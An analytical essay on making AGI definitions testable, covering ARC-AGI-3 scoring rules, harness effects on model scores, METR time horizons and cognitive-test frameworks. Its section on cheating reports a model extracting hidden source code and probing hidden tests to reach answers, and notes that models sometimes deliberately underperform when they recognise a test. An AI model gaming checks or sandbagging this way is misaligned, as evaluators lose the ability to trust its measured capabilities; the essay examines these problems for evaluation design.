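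Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A system that completes only the first four levels cannot score more than 10/15, or 67%, however efficient it is. The final score is the average of the game scores.

The bonus for beating people is less clear, because the paper and the online rules differ. The paper's formula limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, so a level can earn up to 132%. ARC Prize's online rules, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, instead limit the level's score to 115%. Suppose a system earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game, and the baseline for the fifth is 40 actions. It could still score 100% for the game if it took up to 67 actions on the last level under the paper's formula, or up to 47 under the online rules. Under either rule, a system can therefore score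 100% and use more actions than the baseline on some levels, although ARC Prize describes 100% as matching or beating the baseline on every level.

ARC Prize has also changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player. It put the combined effect of this change and the new cap at about half a percentage point, but the effect could be much larger for a system close to the human level. If the second-best player took 30 actions and the median player took 45, a system that takes 45 scores 44% under the old baseline and 100% under the new one. ARC Prize has also updated many of the public games, so a claim about ARC-AGI-3 needs to include the version of the rules and games.

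### "Humans solve 100%" and the average score of 48%

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set. These figures can both be true because the first is the share of games that humans can solve, and the second is the average tester's score.

The 100% is the share of games that at least two people finished independently. ARC Prize revised or dropped candidates that failed this test, so every game in the benchmark is solvable by definition. This doesn't show that most people can solve most of them. In ARC Prize's table for the public games, 145 of 342 plays (42%) reached the end.

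Some hard games meet the requirement that at least two testers finish them. If each of ten testers has only a 20% chance of finishing a game, the chance that at least two finish it is about 62%.

OpenAI's 48% is an average of efficiency scores, with partial credit for unfinished games. A person who completes a five-level game using 1.5 times the baseline number of actions on each level scores 44%. Someone who matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gives up scores 40%. An average tester can therefore score well below 100% on games that people can solve.

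ARC Prize's headline comparison of 100% for humans with less than 1% for AI used two different quantities. The AI figure was an efficiency score, while the human figure was the share of games that at least two people had solved. The forum user momom2 calls the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the testers chose the analysis to get the result they wanted. That seems too harsh, since ARC Prize published its scoring rule and the human replays.

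TechRepublic's later article *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* also compared scores from different sets of games. Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games, while the average tester's estimated 48% comes from the public ones.

### Two settings that tripled a score

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model before Astra, scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's difficulty to the harness.

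Models like Sol write out private reasoning before each reply. ARC Prize's harness discarded that reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes but not the plan behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 pictures. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), people described their thinking aloud as they played the public games, and their successful games took about 950 actions on average.

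OpenAI turned on two features that it also uses in its products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier private reasoning in the history. When the history grows too long, compaction replaces it with a summary. With both features on, Sol scored 38.3% on the public set, up from 13.3%, and produced about one-sixth as much text.

OpenAI ran this comparison itself, on games that anyone can study in advance. Still, the same model played the same games in both conditions, and neither feature provides any information about how to solve them. The increase is therefore good evidence that the official score partly measured how well Sol could play after losing its earlier reasoning.

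This also makes it harder to interpret earlier failures. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one game, GPT-5.5 noticed that objects moved as mirror images but kept considering other theories based on Tetris, Frogger and Pong. ARC Prize concluded that the model had difficulty compressing its observations into a theory, but a model that lost its reasoning after every move might behave in much the same way.

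### Astra's twelve scores

ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private set with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for managing memory, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran each harness at six reasoning settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

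| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

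The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter cost less at every setting. With a pass mark of 90%, Astra would pass with the Provider Adapter and fail with the Standard harness.

With the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as at the low reasoning setting. This may be because a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at the low setting it reasons privately and the harness discards that reasoning. ARC Prize has not reported a test of this explanation.

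ARC Prize runs each evaluation only once, so there is no direct measure of how much these scores vary by chance. The highest of several single runs will also tend to score higher than a repeat of it would. This hardly matters for the Provider Adapter, where all six scores are close together, but only the high setting would meet a definition that required 99%.

A misleading comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% spread widely after the launch, including in TNW's launch coverage. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. With the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

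Astra's semi-private scores also aren't comparable with Sol's 38.3% on the public set, because the games differ in difficulty. ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. The technical paper describes the public games as easier, while the testing policy as of late November 2026 describes them as harder. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the leaderboard, which fits the paper's description. Which set is harder matters because ARC Prize uses the gap between the two sets to look for signs that a model has trained on the test.

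### What efficiency leaves out

In the Provider Adapter at the maximum setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had passed human parity by this measure.

People still cost far less than Astra. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each game they solved. The run in which Astra scored 99.9% cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize's definition requires a system to learn as efficiently as a human but does not specify which resource to measure, so Astra would pass if efficiency is measured in moves but not if it is measured in money.

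RHAE also doesn't measure how much practice a system had before the test, which is central to Chollet's definition. A developer could generate millions of similar games and train a model on them, and the model would then need few moves to learn a new one. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper acknowledges this risk and suggests that something similar happened with the previous two benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colours for ARC's number codes although the prompt never mentioned ARC or explained the codes. Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorising the answers, but an outsider would need the training records to know how much related practice it had.

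Researchers also disagree about which ability the games test. People see a coloured picture, while in these tests the models received the grid as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores depend on perception rather than planning. ARC Prize had concluded that perception was not the obstacle, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game tr87 without a special harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. But the Duke harness let the model run code to retrieve and transform its earlier observations, which may have helped it read the grid. If perception is the main difficulty, a low score is weaker evidence about a system's ability to learn than ARC Prize's definition assumes.

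### Testing the model or the whole system

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about what should count as the system under test.

ARC Prize wants to compare models through the same basic interface. Its researchers also worry that people can build their own intelligence into a harness. The Duke harness, developed using a few of the public games, greatly raised the tr87 score but left Opus 4.6 at 0% on another game, bp35, so the help it gave on tr87 did not carry over to an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize at first kept results from special harnesses off its official leaderboard, arguing that a future AGI should not need outside help to approach a new task. Since Astra, it has reported results from both of its harnesses, with labels.

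OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings that its customers use. Its models learned to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that removes that reasoning handicaps them artificially. The human testers also remembered their own plans from one move to the next. Using the same interface for every model can still put one company's model at a disadvantage if it depends more than another's on the feature that the interface removes.

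*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), recommends evaluating the system as a whole, including any built-in tools. Companies often do not disclose how the parts work, and it may be impossible to separate them. Testing the model alone would also give a poor idea of how the finished product performs.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of counting the harness, the software built around a model, as part of what is tested. The same model would count as more intelligent whenever someone improved that software, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A test meant to measure memory of historical dates measures search instead if the system looks them up on the internet. Burnell and colleagues suggest that human participants should at least have the same tools.

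ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. Astra built a route finder for a maze game and then added separate programs for combat and for guards on patrol. The human testers had no such software, and ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

For a claim about a product, OpenAI and DeepMind have the better case. Customers use the whole system, and a safety regulator has to worry about what it can do. The harness should consist of general features that the company offers to everyone, because otherwise a developer could build a special version for the test. Retained reasoning and compaction meet that condition, since any developer can use them through OpenAI's public interface. Astra's 99.9% is therefore a legitimate score for Astra with those features, though comparing the underlying models still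 requires the Standard harness.

### When the system cheats

A definition also has to specify what counts as doing the task. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

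METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

With a pass mark of 40 hours, the first estimate would fail and the other two would pass. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a capable model, so it is not a neutral compromise.

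Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring whether a system does the work it was given. But it can underestimate ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the problem without cheating. METR believes the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so the estimate depends partly on the prompt.

ARC Prize treats shortcuts more generously. A system that finishes a 20-action level in two actions gets the maximum score for that level, and the cap only prevents a larger bonus. The difference in treatment is reasonable as long as the shortcut uses legal moves within the game, whereas Sol broke the rules of METR's tasks. But an auditor has to distinguish legal shortcuts from rule-breaking, and a surprising solution will sometimes be hard to classify. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and sometimes deliberately perform below their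 ability, which may distort a score under any of these rules.

### What OpenAI claimed for Astra

OpenAI's launch post says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", which is accurate for the Provider Adapter at the high reasoning setting. According to TNW, the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches the score at the maximum setting.

About AGI, Greg Brockman told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic. He added that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI.

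ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not accept it as proof of AGI, because the benchmark's games are closed and rule-bound. When it launched the benchmark, it had warned that even a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. Mike Knoop, the other co-founder, said "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

This is consistent with ARC Prize's earlier use of low model scores as evidence that AGI had not arrived, provided the benchmark is treated as a necessary condition for AGI, though it can look like changing the standard. A system must learn simple games as well as people do to meet ARC Prize's definition, but one that does so may still fall short in other ways.

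More seriously, ARC Prize has not said which results would be sufficient. The paper describes the gap between AI and human-level intelligence as "definitionally a moving target" that requires new benchmarks as AI improves. This is a sensible way to direct research, but if it is also the standard for judging a developer's claim, a system can pass every existing test and still have to pass the next one.

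Even the narrower claim that Astra has beaten ARC-AGI-3 goes beyond the published scores. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper defines beating the benchmark as matching human efficiency on average across all the private games. Astra's published scores cover the 55 semi-private games but not the 55 in the fully private set. Astra would very likely do well on those too, but the distinction would matter in a contract that used the paper's wording.

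ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmark could test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. As of late November 2026, its testing policy still listed ARC-AGI-3 as the latest version.

### Settings to fix before the test

A definition that uses this kind of test must specify at least the following before anyone sees the results. The examples assume someone is claiming that a commercial product meets the definition.

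| Setting | Example of a testable rule |
|---|---|
| System | A dated model version, with the memory features that every customer can use |
| Reasoning setting | The developer names one before the first run |
| Input and tools | Text or images; no web search or code unless the human testers had them |
| Instructions | The full prompt, which the auditor publishes with the result |
| Tasks | Named private sets, with a version number for each game |
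| Prior practice | The developer discloses any training on similar games |
| Human baseline | The median of everyone who tried, with a stated rule for those who did not finish |
| Scoring formula | The exact formula, including where the cap applies |
| Runs | The average of three runs |
| Limits | A maximum cost and a maximum number of actions per level |
| Shortcuts and cheating | A rule for each, and a named person who decides doubtful cases |

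Repeated runs are easier with machines than with people because a tester can restart a model with no memory of the previous attempt. The obstacle is money, since three runs like Astra's best one would cost about $56,000. The limits also have to be realistic. All twelve of Astra's runs cost more than the $10,000 maximum per run set in ARC Prize's testing policy.

A limit on actions can also hide ability. ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline for a level. It considers the effect negligible because finishing that slowly would earn less than 4% for the level. But the levels come in order, so a system stopped on the second level also loses its chance at the later ones, which carry most of the weight in the score.

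A developer claiming that its system does not meet the definition should not be able to choose the harness. If OpenAI had wanted to avoid a safety duty, it could have cited Sol's 13.3% on the public set as evidence of weak learning ability, even though two ordinary settings nearly tripled the score. The definition should let the auditor try any generally available harness and judge the system by the best result, provided a repeat run confirms it.

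## Definitions based on human cognitive tests

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns unfamiliar games, but human intelligence covers much more. Psychologists have spent over a century building tests that measure many abilities in the same person, with procedures that let two examiners reach nearly the same score. Two groups have drawn on this work to make AGI measurable. *A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues in October 2025, gives a definition and scores for two models. Google DeepMind published a plan for a battery of tests in March 2026.

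### How a human battery works

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale and the Woodcock-Johnson tests are among the best-known batteries. An examiner gives one person a series of short subtests over an hour or more. Tasks in the Wechsler include explaining what words mean, copying patterns with coloured blocks and repeating strings of digits backwards.

Test developers write more questions, or items, than a battery needs and try them out on volunteers. They drop an item if people who do well on the rest of the subtest are no more likely to get it right than people who do poorly. They also look for items that are unfairly hard for one group, such as a vocabulary question that depends on growing up in a particular region.

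The examiner follows a manual that specifies what to say, how long to wait, which answers earn credit and when to stop, typically after several wrong answers in a row. This standard administration keeps test-takers from scoring higher with a patient examiner than with a strict one.

The publisher then gives the finished test to a norming sample, a group that resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex, education and region. The fourth edition of the Wechsler adult test used 2,200 Americans, and the fourth edition of the Woodcock-Johnson used more than 7,000.

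A raw score means little without the norming sample. Suppose a 30-year-old gets 42 points on a test where people her age average 36, with a standard deviation of 6. She is one standard deviation above average, which is 115 on the usual IQ scale, where the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. About 84% of her age group would score lower. A 75-year-old with 42 points might get a higher IQ score, because the comparison is with other 75-year-olds.

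Norms also go out of date. Americans' raw scores rose during the 20th century by the equivalent of about three IQ points per decade, so people scored about six IQ points higher against 20-year-old norms than against new ones. An auditor would therefore need to know which test was used and the year its norms were set.

People rarely get exactly the same score twice. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, describes how consistent the scores are. Test makers estimate it by retesting people or by comparing two halves of the same test, and it determines the standard error of measurement:

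SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

Here SD is the standard deviation of the scores and r is the reliability. If SD is 15 and r is 0.91, the standard error is 4.5 points, and someone who scores 100 has a 95% confidence interval of about 91 to 109. A five-point gap between two people's scores may therefore reflect only measurement error.

### From test scores to CHC theory

Someone also has to decide which abilities belong in a battery. Psychologists often use factor analysis for this. It starts from the observation that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, though the link is stronger between some tests than between others. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would produce this pattern. With a single factor, the model is:

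score on test i = λᵢ × F + whatever is specific to test i

F is the person's level on the factor, and λᵢ, the loading, is how strongly test i depends on the factor. If all scores are in standard units, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and an arithmetic test with a loading of 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. If two memory tests with those same loadings correlate at 0.75, they probably have something else in common, and the researcher may add a memory factor.

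Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges cognitive abilities in three layers, or strata. Carroll worked out the strata by reanalysing more than 460 sets of test data for a 1993 book. The bottom stratum contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as memory span, the number of things a person can hold in mind for a few seconds. Narrow abilities that correlate with one another form a broad ability in the middle stratum, such as working memory or visual processing. The top stratum is general intelligence, or g, which accounts for the correlations among the broad abilities.

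Psychologists still disagree about parts of the theory. Horn rejected g, and critics doubt that existing tests can measure many of the broad abilities separately from g. Factor analysis also detects only abilities on which people differ. If everyone remembered yesterday's conversations equally well, memory for conversations would not appear as a factor, even though people depend on it every day.

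### Ten abilities at 10% each

A definition by Dan Hendrycks, Kevin McGrew and their co-authors requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and McGrew helped develop both Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory and the Woodcock-Johnson tests.

Hendrycks and colleagues took ten abilities from the middle stratum, merged or renamed some of them, and gave each 10% of the total score. In people, reasoning tests predict performance on other mental tests unusually well, which would be a reason to give reasoning more weight. The researchers did not assume this holds for AI and chose equal weights, though they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

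Within each ability, a system earns points for narrower abilities, and the rules vary a lot:

- Science knowledge is worth 2 points. A system gets 1 point for a top mark in the American Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry or biology, and 2 points for top marks in any two of these subjects. It can therefore get full marks while knowing no biology.
- Inductive reasoning is worth 4 points, split between puzzles in words and puzzles in pictures. The puzzles are Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern. A system below the human median gets nothing, one between the 50th and 90th percentiles gets half, and one at the 90th or above gets full marks.
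- Visual reasoning is worth 2 points, and the system must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks. A system that scores 99% on four of them and 79% on reading clock faces gets nothing.
- Avoiding hallucinations, or invented facts, is worth 4 points. The system must invent answers to fewer than 5% of the short factual questions in a benchmark called SimpleQA, without searching the internet.
- Speed is worth 10 points, one for each of ten tasks on which the system is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. Time spent thinking counts.

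The standard for a "well-educated adult" therefore varies from test to test. A top mark in an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student at about the 80th percentile of those who take it, full marks on Raven's matrices require the 90th percentile, and the speed tests require only average performance. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% requires mastering everything on the list, which is more than having a college degree. Most graduates would probably fall short, so the full score is a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests.

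The authors graded two OpenAI models themselves:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | – |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | – |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction; adapting to rules that change without warning |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
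| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Hallucinations; some fluency tasks |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning; scanning a scene; part of perception and generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm and music; part of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | |

The first version of the paper put GPT-5 at 58%. The discussion in the corrected version still uses that figure, but the ten scores add up to 57%.

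GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, and 10 of these came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because Hendrycks and colleagues credited it with no ability to handle images or sound. At least a third of the improvement therefore reflects new kinds of input and output, which may be weak evidence of better reasoning. The totals alone do not show this. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the cognitive profile, the separate scores on the ten abilities, alongside the total.

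### How both models scored zero for long-term memory

Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep new information from recent experience. The battery tests it in three ways:

| Kind of memory | Points | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | 4 | Learn the names, jobs and hobbies of fictional people, then say who the botanist is |
| Meaningful | 3 | Read a new 3,000-word story, then explain what drives the characters |
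| Verbatim | 3 | Reproduce a phone number, a set of 10 to 20 words or a circuit diagram |

The tester first presents the material. The system then goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences, or a week's worth in some tasks. Finally, the tester opens a new session, switches off external tools such as internet search, and asks about the material.

A plain language model fails these tests because talking to it does not change its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and a new session starts without the text of the old one. Even if the model answered every question about the botanist correctly two days earlier, it retains nothing about her. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 out of 10, with no points for any of the three kinds of memory.

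To repeat the test, an auditor would first have to decide what counts as forty-eight hours of experience for a model. This is easy to arrange for a person, but for a model it could mean a few conversations or millions of words. Some products also save notes about a user and load them into later sessions, so a system with this feature might well remember a phone number or a preference for the Oxford comma. The testing instructions do not specify whether such notes are part of the system or an external tool.

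Some of the pass marks also look too high for a typical adult. To pass the word test, a system must recall at least 90% of the set, and at least 90% of the words it names must be correct. With 20 words, it can miss at most two and add at most two that weren't in the set. In the Rey Auditory Verbal Learning Test, people hear 15 words five times, and healthy young adults typically remember about 11 of them half an hour later. Most well-educated adults would probably fail the AGI word test after two days unless they rehearsed the words.

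### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that use a system's strengths to make up for its weaknesses. Their main example is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A company can put a whole codebase or months of messages into a large context window, and the model will seem to remember them. They object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience.

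They make a similar objection to search. A model that looks facts up will invent fewer of them, but it still cannot reliably recall what it learned in training and has no lasting memory of its own experiences. They argue that anyone who mistakes these workarounds for real breadth will misjudge how close AGI is.

An auditor can check the part of this objection that concerns results. If long contexts fail after weeks of work, a test that lasts for weeks will show it, so a separate rule against contortions is unnecessary. But if a workaround passes that test, rejecting it means requiring memory to work in a particular way. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, but a customer may not care whether the system stores her instructions in its weights or in a file.

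Forbidding workarounds makes sense when the aim is to diagnose a weakness. A psychologist testing a patient's memory takes away the notebook to see how the patient copes without it. The case for forbidding them is much weaker when the claim is about a product that always includes them. Scores also depend heavily on the test conditions. Compaction, the automatic summary that improved GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, helps a model keep track of a long game, but on its own it would get no credit on the memory tests here, because they begin a new session.

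### Hand grading and missing norms

The definition consists mostly of task descriptions with examples, and people decide whether a system can do the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to publish their own estimates and leave readers to judge whether the scores are reasonable. The battery gives up to 6 points for the quality of a system's voice and of the images and videos it makes, and this score depends heavily on the grader's taste. GPT-5 got 4 points, but a very strict grader could have given it none and a generous one all 6, so its total could have been anywhere from 53% to 59%.

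Task descriptions keep the definition usable when a benchmark becomes outdated, since graders can use the best tests available at the time. Where the definition names a benchmark, a good score is usually necessary but not sufficient. Under the definition, graders should also rephrase questions in case the model has memorised the answers. But there is no general limit on how far a score may fall on the rephrased questions before the system loses its points.

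The lack of a norming sample is a bigger problem. No group of well-educated adults took the whole battery to show how they would score. Some of the human levels come from earlier studies, such as 86% accuracy on a logic benchmark or a 5.83% word error rate when transcribing clear speech. Others, including the 80% for visual reasoning, are round numbers with no stated link to human performance.

Without such a sample, nobody knows what a typical adult would score or how well the battery distinguishes between people. The 57% score also has no reported reliability figure or confidence interval, so it is unclear whether a system that scored 60% would be more capable. Aguilera Briones gave this family of definitions a high mark for testability, which seems generous given that manuals for human test batteries report these statistics.

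The tests are also in English and lean towards American culture, as the authors acknowledge. A well-educated adult in Osaka might fail the popular culture test because it includes completing a line of "White Christmas".

In August 2026, the project's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is the score of a model from 2025. At least one of GPT-5's zeros may be out of date. It got no point for adapting to changing rules, an ability that the paper links to ARC-AGI-3, and Astra has since done well on those games. However, the point depends on a card-sorting test, so a grader could not award it to Astra based on the games alone.

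### Google DeepMind's framework

Burnell and colleagues argue that existing efforts, including the definition by Hendrycks's group, cover too little of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their own list draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science more broadly. It contains eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, or producing text, speech and actions
- attention
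- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting habits

Problem solving and social cognition bring the total to ten. Both require several of the basic faculties at once.

The appendix breaks these down into many smaller abilities, some of which never appear in an IQ test. Forgetting counts as an ability because a system needs to discard outdated information. Deception also counts, though Burnell and colleagues note that it could be harmful. A developer that trained its model never to deceive anyone might lower the model's social cognition score, unless the testers could tell refusal from inability. The list also includes generating internal thoughts, which the authors concede may be impossible to evaluate directly.

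The testing plan is closer to one a psychologist would use. It starts with a broad set of tasks, some of which isolate a single ability to show where a system is weak. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, because a system may do well on multiple-choice questions and badly when it has to write its own answer. They should also be kept private, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.

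A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States). They want to include a wide range of people, but also to compare AI with the knowledge and skills that people usually develop through schooling and adult life.

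The resulting profile shows the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. The paper gives three hypothetical examples. One system falls below the human median on at least one faculty and would probably struggle with some real work. Another is above the median on all ten. A third reaches the 99th percentile on all ten and can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues consider a shortfall in any faculty enough to show that a system lacks human generality, but they do not set a pass mark for AGI.

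Measuring a percentile near the top precisely requires a large sample of people. In a sample of 200, a system at the 99th percentile would have about two people above it, and if one more person happened to outscore it, its rank would drop by half a percentage point. With 1,000 people, about ten would be above it, and the 95% confidence interval for its percentile would run from roughly 98.4% to 99.6%.

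The plan also doesn't specify how to combine results from several tasks into one score for a faculty. Testers could average them or use item response theory, the method behind Epoch's index. The choice could decide the verdict. The memory faculty, for instance, includes both general facts and specific events. A model that knows far more facts than any person but forgets every conversation could score above or below the human median, depending on how the two are weighted.

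### What DeepMind has produced so far

The March paper included no human results and no scores for real systems. Burnell and colleagues found good tests scarcest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They therefore launched a competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, for outsiders to design tests of these five faculties. Prizes totalled $200,000, entries closed on 16 April and results were due on 1 June 2026.

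One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition by two researchers at an AI company based in the Isle of Man, according to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026). GAUGE measures whether a model can recognize its own uncertainty and whether it then declines to answer. The test is meant to detect gaps between the two, such as when a model rates its chance of being right at 30% but answers anyway. The researchers tested eight models on questions from mathematics, logic and general knowledge.

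This comes from a press release by the winners' employer, which gives no scores for the eight models and mentions no human participants. GAUGE could supply tasks for one of the ten faculties, but calculating a percentile would still require people to take the same test.

In November, DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026), a benchmark of 544 prompts that tests for a different weakness, unreliability. The prompts are simple, everyday questions, and the aim is to see whether a model answers them correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). DeepMind is also offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find more tasks that leading models still fail.

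Reliability of this kind also matters for a cognitive profile, because Burnell and colleagues list random variation between runs as a source of uncertainty. If a model answers each question correctly 95% of the time, it has only a 77% chance of getting a given question right five times in a row. A model that always answers the same 95% of questions correctly and always fails the rest would have the same average score. But a set of everyday questions cannot measure all ten faculties in a cognitive profile.

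### How ready the two frameworks are for an audit

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | CHC abilities, with separate scores for knowledge, mathematics and speed | Separate scores for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition |
| Comparison group | A "well-educated adult", whose level varies from test to test | A representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education |
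| Scoring | Points that add up to 100%, plus a profile | A percentile for each faculty |
| Tools | A separate rule for some tests, such as search for current affairs but not for recalling facts | The whole system with its built-in tools, and the same tools for people |
| Published scores | GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, from the authors | None in the March paper |
| What an auditor still needs | Norms, stricter grading rules and repeated runs | Finished tasks, human results, a scoring formula and a pass mark |

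The same system could look different under the two frameworks. A model with poor social skills would lose only a few points under the definition by Hendrycks's group, which scores these skills as parts of other abilities. For example, understanding what other people believe is worth 2 points under reasoning. In DeepMind's profile, the same weakness would stand out as a low percentile in one of the ten faculties.

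Slow responses could lower a system's Hendrycks score by up to 10 points. Burnell and colleagues also want testers to measure speed, but they do not count it as a faculty, partly because it depends on hardware and the network.

The frameworks also differ on memory aids. DeepMind's covers what a system can do, regardless of how it does it, so a model that remembered last week's conversation through saved notes could get credit for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues might call this a "contortion". DeepMind's rule is easier to audit because an auditor can test whether the system remembers but may have no access to how its memory works.

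An auditor could start using the Hendrycks battery now, but a second auditor might reach a different total. DeepMind's plan would give more trustworthy results if someone builds the tasks and tests enough people. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Paying 1,000 adults $20 an hour for ten hours of tests each would cost $200,000, the same as the prize money in the Kaggle competition.

In the meantime, researchers could give the Hendrycks tasks to a sample like the one DeepMind describes to learn which pass marks educated adults reach. They could also have two graders mark the same answers to see how much the total depends on the grader. Human results alone would not establish that a task measures the same ability in a machine as in a person.

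## Whether a human test measures the same ability in a machine

Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from an hour of testing because human abilities tend to go together. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between two human cognitive tests at 0.45 to 0.50. With a correlation of 0.5, people who score two standard deviations above average on one test typically score about one standard deviation above average on the other. A battery of tests predicts a person's performance on other tests better than a single test does.

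People often reason about machines in the same way:

1. People who do well on this test tend to do well on a wide range of other tasks.
2. The system does well on this test.
3. So the system will probably do well on a wide range of other tasks.

Inferring a system's abilities from a human test also requires assuming that those abilities are correlated as they are in people. Most people who can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads are probably good at mathematics. A pocket calculator can multiply them instantly but cannot prove a theorem.

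Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure. It depends on the test taker, so a mental arithmetic test can have high construct validity for adults and none for calculators.

### Digit span

In a digit span test, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the person repeats it. Most adults manage about seven. They can't see the digits, so the score reflects how much they can hold in mind at once. People also need this capacity to do mental arithmetic or follow a long sentence, which helps explain why digit span correlates with other tests.

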